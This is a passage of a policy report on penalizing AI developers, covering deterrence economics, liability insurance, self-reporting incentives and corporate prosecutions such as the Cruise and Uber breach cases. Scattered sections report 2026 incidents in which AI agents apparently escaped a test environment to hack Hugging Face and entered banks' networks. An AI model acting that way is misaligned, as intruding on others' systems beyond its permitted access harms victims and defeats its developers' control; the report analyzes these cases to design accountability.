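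SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million both for failing to publish a safety document and for lying about a catastrophic risk. Penalties depend on severity, so a court could impose a much smaller one for the missing document. But the two penalties can never differ by more than $1 million per violation, or $250,000 on average if the chance of punishment is 25 percent. New York's higher maximum for later violations gives a company a reason not to repeat a breach, but no reason to choose a reversible first breach over an irreversible one.

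Penalizing each violation separately can help deter cover-ups. A developer that has lost its model weights by breaking its security promises might already owe the maximum penalty for that violation. If lying about the loss adds no further penalty, the developer has little financial reason to tell the truth. SB 53 treats certain false statements and failures to report as separate violations, so a cover-up can increase the total penalty, although the amounts are small.

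### Companies that cannot pay

A penalty larger than a company's assets deters it no more than a penalty equal to them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like one for $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only $100 million. It may then also spend too little on the plant's safety.

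Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and its model might cause $10 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $15 million would reduce the chance of this harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would spare the public $100 million of expected harm, but it would save the developer only $10 million, because the developer can lose at most $1 billion. Under strict liability, which makes the developer pay for harm no matter how careful it was, it will skip the precaution.

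A negligence rule works better in this example because a company pays only if it took too little care. If a court would accept the precaution as enough, buying it frees the developer from its whole expected liability of $20 million, so spending $15 million makes sense. Shavell found that negligence makes the problem less severe but does not remove it. If the precaution cost $25 million, the developer would skip it under either rule, even though the public would still be much better off with it.

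Civil penalties for breaking a safety duty have a similar advantage. An authority can penalize a company for the careless act itself, in an amount the company can afford, before the carelessness causes more harm than the company could pay for.

Economists once used the same terms for offenders who escape detection and offenders who cannot pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two. The difference matters for Becker's condition because a higher penalty can make up for a low chance of detection only while the company has money left to take. Suppose a start-up with $40 million would gain $50 million from a violation. A court could take at most $90 million. With a 25 percent chance of punishment, the violation costs the start-up $22.5 million on average, which is less than the gain, so it breaks the rule. The chance of punishment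 would have to exceed about 56 percent to deter it.

Large developers have much more to lose, but they can also cause much more harm, and a company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests making parties with some control over the injurer liable too, which could include a parent company. Another option is to require a minimum amount of assets, but this would also shut out some safe operators. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might do millions of dollars of damage, but its expected damage is only about $100,000. An owner who could afford the $100,000 might still fail a $2 million asset test. For AI, a high minimum would exclude universities and small companies, leaving only the largest developers.

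For the most serious harms, no company could have enough assets to make a penalty an adequate deterrent. If a model contributed to $1 trillion of damage and the chance of punishment was 25 percent, the penalty would have to be $4 trillion for the expected penalty to equal the harm. Money also cannot compensate people who have died, and a disaster large enough to disable the courts would leave nobody to order the payment. The threat of a later penalty does little to deter such a disaster, so the law has to affect the company's decisions before the harm occurs.

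### Rules in advance

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide whether society should control a risk by making people pay for harm or by setting safety rules beforehand:

- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for the full harm
- whether the party might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run.

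For irremediable AI breaches, the second and third factors favor rules set in advance, because the harm can exceed the developer's assets and a person harmed by someone using a stolen model may never learn whose model it was. The first factor favors liability, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. The fourth probably favors liability too, since courts spend money only on cases that somebody brings, while inspectors must check careful companies as well as careless ones.

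Rules that apply before an incident can also reduce the penalty needed for deterrence. A company that stores its model weights insecurely might have a 25 percent chance of punishment if the authority investigates only after a theft. If regular inspections raised that chance to 80 percent, a penalty of $62.5 million would deter as much as a $200 million penalty would without them, and the inspectors might find the weakness before a thief did. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could have the same effects. They recommend periodic detailed reviews, additional reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

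The main objection to safety rules is that a regulator who knows too little will write the wrong ones. Rules also don't make a company pay for the risk that remains after it complies, so it may still take on too much risky work. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using rules and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone. The rules set a minimum level of care that even a company with no money must meet, and liability gives richer companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger the regulator has missed.

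Using both safety standards and liability can also deter too much. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that fear of lawsuits may stop a company from doing things that benefit society more than the company, such as some innovation. They suggest that companies that comply with safety standards should face reduced penalties or, in some situations, no liability. Reduced penalties seem safer for frontier AI, because full immunity would remove the incentive to deal with dangers that the standards had not anticipated, which are common in AI.

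### Charging for disasters that have not happened

An AI disaster could be so large that no company could pay for the harm and no insurer would cover it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making developers pay for the risk of these uninsurable disasters before one occurs. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, an amount on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been disastrous.

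Suppose a type of test has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident with $10 million of damage and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $5 million per test, but the developer will never pay it, since a disaster would bankrupt the company. To charge the developer an average of $5 million per test, a court would have to add $500 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller incident occurred. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $5 million per test on eliminating the risk of disaster.

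This fits an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where the damage was small but the agents had escaped their developer's control. It could also give developers a strong incentive to prevent the failures most likely to lead to permanent harm.

The hardest part is the one-in-a-million estimate. If the true chance is one in 100 million, the right award is $5 million, and a jury has no reliable way to tell which estimate is correct. American law also limits such awards. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness, and California requires clear evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy the Constitution, and the award in this example is 50 times the compensation. A legislature could loosen the conduct requirement, but awards would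 still have to satisfy the constitutional limit. And if the dangerous kind of failure never causes a smaller incident first, courts will have no case in which to impose the penalty.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance is another way to deter companies that could not pay for the harm they cause. A developer would have to buy coverage for the full harm, and the premium would reflect the risk even if the harm was many times the developer's assets. Companies with few assets have little reason to buy this coverage voluntarily. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else.

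Insurance can also make companies less careful because the insurer pays for the accident, a problem known as moral hazard. Shavell imagined a utility worth $200 million that had to carry a $1 billion policy. Without the policy, it might have paid for frequent inspections to protect its $200 million, but with the policy it might not bother. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful only when insurers can observe how careful they are. An insurer could check whether a developer encrypts its weights and limits who can copy them, but would find it harder to check whether managers listen when a tester raises a concern.

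Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurers could act as private regulators of frontier AI. They can charge careless developers more, monitor them, refuse coverage to those that ignore safety standards and pay for safety research. Trout expects this to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders instead of the developer's customers, because market pressure is weakest there. For example, a developer may lose no customers when its stolen model harms strangers.

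The outcome depends on the design of the insurance requirement. Trout opposes a broad requirement with low coverage limits. The better version would cover only catastrophic risks that insurance policies usually exclude. It would encourage a few large developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each member would then have a reason to watch the others, since one developer's disaster would cost them all. The requirement would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer that insures itself through a subsidiary still bears its own risk.

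Critics doubt that anyone can price the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Trout answers that insurers have priced catastrophic risks, including nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics. But some insurers have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A mutual owned by a handful of competing developers could also become lenient toward all of them. Insurers may not even want the business. Some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who urge governments to decide quickly so that developers know whether they are covered.

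Insurance is more useful for compensation than for penalties. Many jurisdictions do not let companies insure against fines or punitive damages, since the insurer would then bear the punishment. Insurance also cannot cover the largest harms in full. A $10 billion policy would cover only 1 percent of a $1 trillion harm, and rules that apply before an incident have to deal with the rest.

### When it pays to report

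All of these methods work better if the authority learns of the breach, and when model weights are stolen, the developer may be the only one who can report it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained how to make reporting worthwhile in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company reports a breach if the penalty it would face after reporting is lower than the expected penalty for hiding it.

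With a $200 million penalty and a 25 percent chance of punishment, hiding a violation costs a company $50 million on average. If the authority charges companies that report themselves $49 million, reporting is cheaper. Deterrence hardly changes, because a company considering a violation still expects to lose about $50 million. If 100 companies break the rule, the authority could catch 25 of them and collect $5 billion, or hear from all 100 and collect $4.9 billion. Self-reporting would also save the authority the cost of investigating those companies, and companies that dislike risk would prefer a certain payment to a gamble.

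Completely forgiving companies that report their own violations would be a mistake. A company that gained $50 million from a violation could report it, pay nothing and keep the money. Under Becker's condition, the violation would then always be profitable.

Companies also consider what happens after a report becomes known. Suppose publicity would cost a company $5 million in legal fees and lost customers, whether it reports or gets caught.

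| | $200 million penalty | $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of hiding, without publicity costs | $50 million | $250,000 |
| Average cost of hiding, with publicity costs | $51.25 million | $1.5 million |
| Highest penalty at which reporting is still cheaper, with publicity costs | Just under $46.25 million | None |

With the $1 million penalty, the company would hide the breach even if reporting carried no penalty, because publicity would cost it $5 million and it expects to lose only $1.5 million by hiding. Leniency encourages reporting only if the normal penalty is large. Keeping reports confidential, as California and New York do, also encourages reporting by reducing the cost of publicity.

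When a company discovers a breach, its decision to report depends on how likely it thinks it is to be punished for hiding it, and for a breach like the Medicare one that chance may be very low. If the company thinks its chance of being caught is only 5 percent, hiding costs $10 million on average, and a reporting penalty of $49 million will not persuade it to come forward. Cutting the reporting penalty below $10 million could persuade it, but would make a violation worth $50 million profitable. The authority would do better to keep the reporting penalty near $50 million and raise the penalty for hiding above $1 billion, although this works only against a company that has $1 billion.

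*Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Robert Innes, 1999) added another reason to encourage companies to report themselves. A company that reports can start cleaning up at once, while one that hides cleans up only if it is caught. Suppose a prompt clean-up of a chemical spill costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of damage, a net benefit of $30 million. If the authority catches a quarter of the spills in time, the average benefit is $7.5 million per spill. If every company reports, the average rises to $30 million.

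Innes's argument can be extended to stolen model weights, which nobody can clean up, because the benefit comes from preventing further damage, and someone other than the violator can do that. After a theft, most of the damage may still be to come. If warning the people who maintain important software costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of damage from attacks, a prompt report is worth as much as it was for the chemical spill, even though every stolen copy remains in circulation.

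The strength of the argument for self-reporting therefore depends on how much harm is still to come. Admitting to a false safety report early enough can stop a release, but admitting to it a year later may help only with the next model. If a chatbot has contributed to a death, a report cannot help the victim, but it may protect other people using the same product. Where no further harm is possible, Innes's reason no longer applies. Kaplow and Shavell's reasons, lower enforcement costs and a certain payment, still apply because they do not depend on a clean-up.

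This suggests rewarding fast reporting more than reporting itself. In the example with the $200 million penalty, a company might pay $40 million if it reports within three days and $49 million if it reports within a month. The lower amount would no longer deter violations that bring in between $40 million and $49 million. That may be acceptable for stolen weights, where a month's delay can make a warning useless, but not for a breach whose harm is already complete. SB 53 sets no discount for companies that report, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation leaves little room for one.

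## Prosecuting companies and their officers

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which any developer large enough to be fined under the law takes in as revenue in less than a day. A prison sentence would worry executives more than a fine. But prosecutors must usually prove that somebody acted with intent or knowledge, and an AI system can do serious damage without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

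### What a conviction adds to a fine

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fines, while an executive who goes to prison bears the punishment personally. Prosecuting executives is therefore useful when a company is judgment-proof. A start-up with $40 million cannot pay a $200 million penalty, but its founders can go to prison just as the managers of a rich company can.

A conviction also damages a company's reputation and can cause it to lose government contracts. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies that summer and soon collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury badly, but by then little of the firm remained. Prosecutors often prefer deferred prosecution agreements partly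 because an appeal may not repair the damage from a conviction.

Prosecutors also have strong powers to gather evidence. They can obtain search warrants and have a grand jury demand documents. A US company, unlike a person, cannot refuse on the ground that the documents would incriminate it.

After a conviction, a court can supervise the company for years. In 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to the California utility PG&E exploded and killed eight people. A jury later convicted PG&E of willfully violating pipeline safety law and obstructing an agency's proceeding. According to the Justice Department, the judge put the company on probation, with an outside compliance and ethics monitor and 10,000 hours of community service. The criminal fine was only $3 million, while California's utilities regulator had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty. Supervision did not prevent one of PG&E's power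 lines from starting a wildfire in 2018, while the company was still on probation. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the fire.

A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a regulator seeking a civil penalty typically has to show only that a violation was more likely than not. US federal courts hold a company responsible for an employee's crime if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The prosecutor must show that an employee committed the crime with the intent it requires, but not that the board knew.

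### The Cruise case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Companies must report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarized the crash on a video call with the agency the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written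 report that left out the dragging, although the report had to cover what happened after the impact. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were a danger to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Chapman reported in *NHTSA* (2024). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

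In 2024, three authorities penalized Cruise over its account of a 2023 crash. TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) gives the amount of the penalty from the state utilities regulator, which also oversees taxi services.

| Authority | Amount | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Settled allegations of a cover-up |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | A plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings for two years, with an optional third |
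| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A safety compliance program, yearly reports and cooperation for three years |

The prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation, and Cruise admitted the charge in a deferred prosecution agreement. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings, sharing some confidential legal documents and making witnesses available. They also noted that the employees Cruise held responsible no longer worked there. They announced no charges against any individual.

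Despite the admission, it is not certain that anyone at Cruise meant to deceive NHTSA. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise could also have told a jury that it had handed over the video, but it settled, so no jury heard either argument.

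Prosecutors charged Cruise even though it had given NHTSA the video. Their decision is a warning to AI developers that giving a regulator complete records does not excuse a written summary that omits the most important fact. A regulator that receives thousands of pages of an agent's logs will depend on the summary even more than NHTSA did.

### The fines and the lost permit

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. In December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping, so the penalties amounted to less than one day of the expected savings.

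The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It took effect immediately and stopped Cruise from carrying paying passengers in its main market, while the fines came the following year. Cruise never got its California driverless permits back.

It is harder to say how much of this damage came from the concealment. The state might have suspended the permits because of the danger alone, and General Motors attributed the closure to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. But the concealment must have made recovery harder, because a regulator deciding whether to return a permit has to rely on what the company says about its cars.

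A frontier developer needs no permit, so one that concealed a failure in the same way might face similar fines and lose some customers' trust without having to stop work.

### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The FTC was investigating a 2014 data breach at Uber, and Sullivan testified to the agency under oath in November 2016. The Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* reports that ten days later, Sullivan learned that hackers had exploited the same weakness again. This time, they stole data that included records associated with about 57 million users and drivers.

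Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken any data. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out" and hid the breach from the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC. In 2017, he lied about it to Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

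In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick imposed three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Orrick said the sentence was light because the case was the first of its kind, and warned that future offenders would go to prison, according to the Daily Journal's *Uber security chief gets probation, fine for hiding breach* (2023).

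A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court declined to review it on June 29, 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

Sullivan argued on appeal that the jury might have convicted him for withholding information that he personally had no duty to give the FTC. The Ninth Circuit answered in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) that Uber did have such a duty, and that the jury must have found that Sullivan willfully caused Uber to break it. A safety chief at an AI company who keeps a failed test out of the company's answers to a federal investigation could be guilty in the same way, even if only the company has a legal duty to answer.

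Sullivan also argued that the nondisclosure agreements had retroactively authorized the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges rejected this because authorization depends on whether the hackers had permission at the time of access. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents break into another company's systems cannot make the intrusion lawful by persuading the victim to approve it later.

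### Why the lie is easier to prosecute than the failure

Nobody faced criminal charges for the software that dragged the pedestrian or for Uber's weak security. Uber avoided prosecution through a 2022 agreement in which it admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach and promised to cooperate in the case against Sullivan.

A lie usually has an identifiable author and a date, and the author's messages may show what they knew. Prosecutors could prove that Cruise's report was incomplete by comparing it with the video. To prove that the software was criminally unsafe, they would have had to trace its design through many engineers' work and show that someone knowingly accepted the danger. Laws against obstruction and false records also cover most federal investigations, so prosecutors can use them without waiting for an AI law.

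PG&E's conviction shows that prosecutors can punish a safety failure if the law is specific enough. Federal pipeline law sets detailed safety duties and makes it a crime to break them knowingly and willfully. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose only civil penalties, and the EU's AI Office can fine a developer but cannot prosecute it. The FRONTIER Act would add prison terms, but only for defying an emergency order.

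Laws against lying also leave a gap when a company says nothing. The obstruction law used against Sullivan applies only if an agency's proceeding is already under way and the defendant knows about it. A developer whose model weights are stolen may not be under investigation or have any duty to report the theft. In that case, it can usually stay silent without committing a crime, however much danger its silence creates. Prosecutors could bring charges in more of these cases if legislatures first required companies to report incidents or answer questions.

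### When nobody intended the break-in

The main US hacking law makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. As in Australia, a prosecutor has to prove that a person at the company, rather than the AI agent, had that intent.

| What people at the developer knew | Likely position under this law |
|---|---|
| They told the agent to break in | A crime, with the agent as their tool |
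| They discovered the break-in and let it continue | Possibly a crime from then on |
| They strongly suspected it and avoided finding out | Uncertain, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge but the law requires intent |
| They carelessly failed to foresee or notice it | Probably no crime |

The public evidence about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's staff misread the June 27 alert, fits the last row best. A prosecutor could argue that a company that tells a model to hack intends hacking, but OpenAI was testing the model in an environment it controlled, and attacking machines with their owner's permission is a security test, not a crime. Internal messages could change this assessment if they showed that someone realized the agents were attacking Hugging Face and let them continue.

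Large companies divide up work, which makes intent harder to prove. One engineer might know that a test environment has a security flaw, another that the model is unusually good at hacking, and a third that an alert has gone off. Together, they know enough to predict an attack that none of them has predicted. Some US courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, but courts are much more reluctant to combine several people's states of mind into an intent.

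The lack of intent can also protect an officer who covers up an incident. Misprision requires an underlying felony, which Uber's hackers had committed. If an AI agent's intrusion is not a crime because nobody intended it, an officer who hides it is not guilty of misprision. The officer could still be guilty of obstruction, but only if an investigation had begun.

### Criminal inquiries in 2026

No prosecutor has announced charges against a frontier developer over the 2026 agent intrusions, but two US states have opened criminal investigations into OpenAI.

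On November 18, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes confirmed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that their agents had entered banks' networks, as reported in Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành xâm nhập* (2026). Mayes's office was gathering access logs from banks and had not decided whether to bring charges. It did not name the banks or the other companies. In October, large banks had begun blocking outside agents from logging into customers' accounts. How each agent got access will matter, because it is harder to call it a break-in when an agent uses a willing customer's password than when it finds its own way in.

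Florida's investigation concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and injured six. Prosecutors reviewed the suspected gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and in April 2026 Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI had aided the crime. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier said ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person". Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it, but prosecutors normally have to show that the helper intended the crime to happen. OpenAI told Engadget that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and was not responsible. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had also shared information with law enforcement without waiting for a request.

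The subpoena covers OpenAI's policies on users' threats and on reporting possible crimes to the police, along with lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. These records could show whether anyone at the company knew of a threat. The same question arose in Canada, where OpenAI had reportedly flagged a suspected mass shooter's account in 2025 without telling the police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). Evidence that an employee read a threat and did nothing would make that employee easier to blame, but it would not establish that they intended a murder.

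In September, Uthmeier called for a new law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, as Espy reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). The request suggests that Uthmeier is unsure how far existing law reaches.

The FBI was alerted to the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The bureau declined to comment in July and has not publicly confirmed an investigation of OpenAI. Alabama's inquiry into the attack concerns the state's consumer protection law, and California's lawsuit is civil. In Australia, a government taskforce was to consider whether the Medicare breach was a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but the police had not opened an investigation by November.

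### Punishing a failure to prevent harm

Britain faced a similar problem with corporate bribery. English courts could generally convict a company only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" had the necessary intent. A large company could therefore profit from bribes and usually escape conviction as long as its directors did not know about them.

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty of an offense if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any manager knew about the bribe. The company has a defense if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and nobody goes to prison under this section. Parliament later created similar offenses for helping tax evasion and, from September 2025, for fraud that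 benefits a large organization.

Australia has agreed to consider a failure-to-prevent offense for AI, but a legislature could not simply copy section 7 of the Bribery Act, which requires somebody to have paid a bribe with a guilty mind. An AI agent cannot have a guilty mind, so the legislature would have to define the offense by what a company's system did, such as entering another organization's computer without permission. Once the prosecutor had proved that, the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

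Under such a law, the central question in a case about the Hugging Face attack would be whether OpenAI acted reasonably when it continued testing after the June 27 alert. A court could answer that from the company's records and expert evidence without deciding what any engineer intended.

Critics can object that nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable for a new technology, and that a criminal conviction loses some of its moral force if it requires no guilty mind. The uncertainty about precautions is a good reason for the government to publish guidance, as Britain did on bribery, and to limit the offense to serious events. The objection is weaker for dangers the industry already knows about. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent escaping from a test. The defense of having taken reasonable precautions is also essential.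 If Florida punished companies for their chatbots' crimes without such a defense, a developer with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none, and would have less reason to pay for them.

### Duties on named officers

A legislature can also make particular executives responsible for safety. The US has long done this for food and drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents that inspectors found in one of its warehouses. He had not intended the problem but had the authority to correct it. He was fined $50 on each of five counts, but a court would be much less willing to impose a long prison term without proof of a guilty mind.

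Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes a narrower duty. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an internet company to name a senior manager responsible for its answers to a request for information. If the company commits an offense by withholding information or lying, the manager may also be guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

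American executives already certify their companies' financial reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was willful. Requiring a similar certification for AI safety reports would help prosecutors. If a report hid a failed test, they could focus on whether the officer who signed it knew about the failure at the time. The law would also have to require officers to make proper inquiries before signing, because otherwise they would be safest knowing as little as possible.

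Naming the officer in advance could also make it harder for a chief executive to let a subordinate take the blame. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the agreement with the hackers, but prosecutors charged only Sullivan.

### Would prosecution make companies hide more?

An internal investigation produces the documents and witness statements that a prosecutor needs. If employees fear prison, they may refuse to talk to the company's investigators, and its lawyers may advise it to write less down or stop investigating. Ruberry reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (2026) that by October, OpenAI faced growing legal risks after warning organizations about incidents it had found in its old test records. To avoid similar risks, another developer could decide not to search its records at all.

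A British case gives companies some reason to worry that reporting their own wrongdoing may not spare them prosecution. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, discovered bribery by its staff and reported it to the police. Prosecutors charged it under section 7 of the Bribery Act anyway, and in 2018 a jury rejected its defense that its procedures had been adequate. The company was dormant by then and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

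Supporters of prosecution can reply that prosecutors should reserve leniency for companies that report promptly. The Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted such a policy in May 2025. It will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct. Cruise would not have qualified, because it offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating.

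Leniency for companies does not necessarily make their employees more candid. Cruise earned credit partly because the people responsible had left, so an engineer might expect that reporting a failure would save the company but end their own career. This gives the engineer a reason to hide the failure from the company, as Sullivan hid the breach from Khosrowshahi. A leniency policy should therefore also protect employees who promptly tell their employer or the authorities. Prosecutors in other jurisdictions would need to agree to the policy too, since a promise from federal prosecutors does not bind Florida, Arizona or Australia.

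Prosecutors could promise not to charge a company over an unintended intrusion that it reports within three days, but still charge any company that files a false report. They would give up little by making this promise, because under current law they can rarely prove that such an intrusion was a crime.

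## Whether penalties change what other developers do

When a breach cannot be remedied, punishing it is useful mainly for general deterrence, the effect on other companies. Nobody has measured this effect among AI developers, and no authority has yet penalized a developer over the agent intrusions of 2026. The best evidence comes from studies of workplaces, paper mills and websites, where researchers could compare many similar firms.

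### Workplaces and paper mills

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, standardized its practice of sending press releases about employers with large penalties to local newspapers and trade publications. Most regional offices issued one when an employer's penalties reached $40,000, and the rest used a cutoff of $45,000. OSHA did not disclose these cutoffs to the public. An employer with a $41,000 penalty would usually get a press release, while a very similar employer with a $39,000 penalty would not. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference in publicity to measure how the press releases affected other employers.

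After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers, and serious accidents at those workplaces also became less common. For comparison, the American Economic Association cites research in which a typical inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

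Employers just above and just below the cutoff owed similar penalties, so the study measures the effect of publicizing a penalty, not of the penalty itself. In the draft, Johnson found an improvement only in areas with strong labor unions. This suggests that employers worried mainly about how their own workers would react. They had little reason to expect an inspector, since OSHA and its state counterparts visited less than 1 percent of the workplaces they regulated in 2016.

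Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured the effect of fines more directly, using data from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities. The mills had to report water pollution every month, and inspectors visited each one about once a year. In an average month, just over 2 percent of the mills broke their pollution limits.

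One additional fine reduced the violation rate among mills across the state by about two-thirds over the following year. Nearly all of this came from the regulator's tougher reputation, which affected the other mills almost as much as the one that paid. The reputation effect reduced the rate by 64 percent in the first year but only 27 percent in the second. Making a fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by only about 0.1 percent, so the size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

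The mills reported their own pollution, so some might have responded to another mill's fine by underreporting. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported differently when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. An authority that relies on AI developers' incident reports also risks underreporting, and it usually has no inspector to help check the reports.

Shimshack and Ward found in *Enforcement and over-compliance* that many mills already within their legal limits cut pollution further when regulators fined other mills. If AI developers behaved similarly, a penalty for careless testing could improve safety even at companies that had broken no rule.

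### Why a wider review finds less

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) searched more broadly and found less encouraging results. It collected 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate offending, and calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of intervention and study. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Punishment by itself had no consistent effect. Combinations of measures had a small effect, with a correlation of about 0.1 at the company level, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

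Less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence, which is a reason to be suspicious of large effects. But most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies, so the review could easily have missed a real effect. Many studies may also have overlooked effects beyond the punished firm. According to Shimshack and Ward, earlier research on environmental enforcement examined only the punished plant, and so would have missed most of the effect they found.

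*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a review of 58 studies, similarly found that only combined measures had a consistent deterrent effect. A commentary on it, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, describes increased inspections as particularly important. The finding about combined measures favors the EU's approach to AI over a single lawsuit, because the AI Office can combine several powers, though it has publicly used only one so far.

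### Privacy fines

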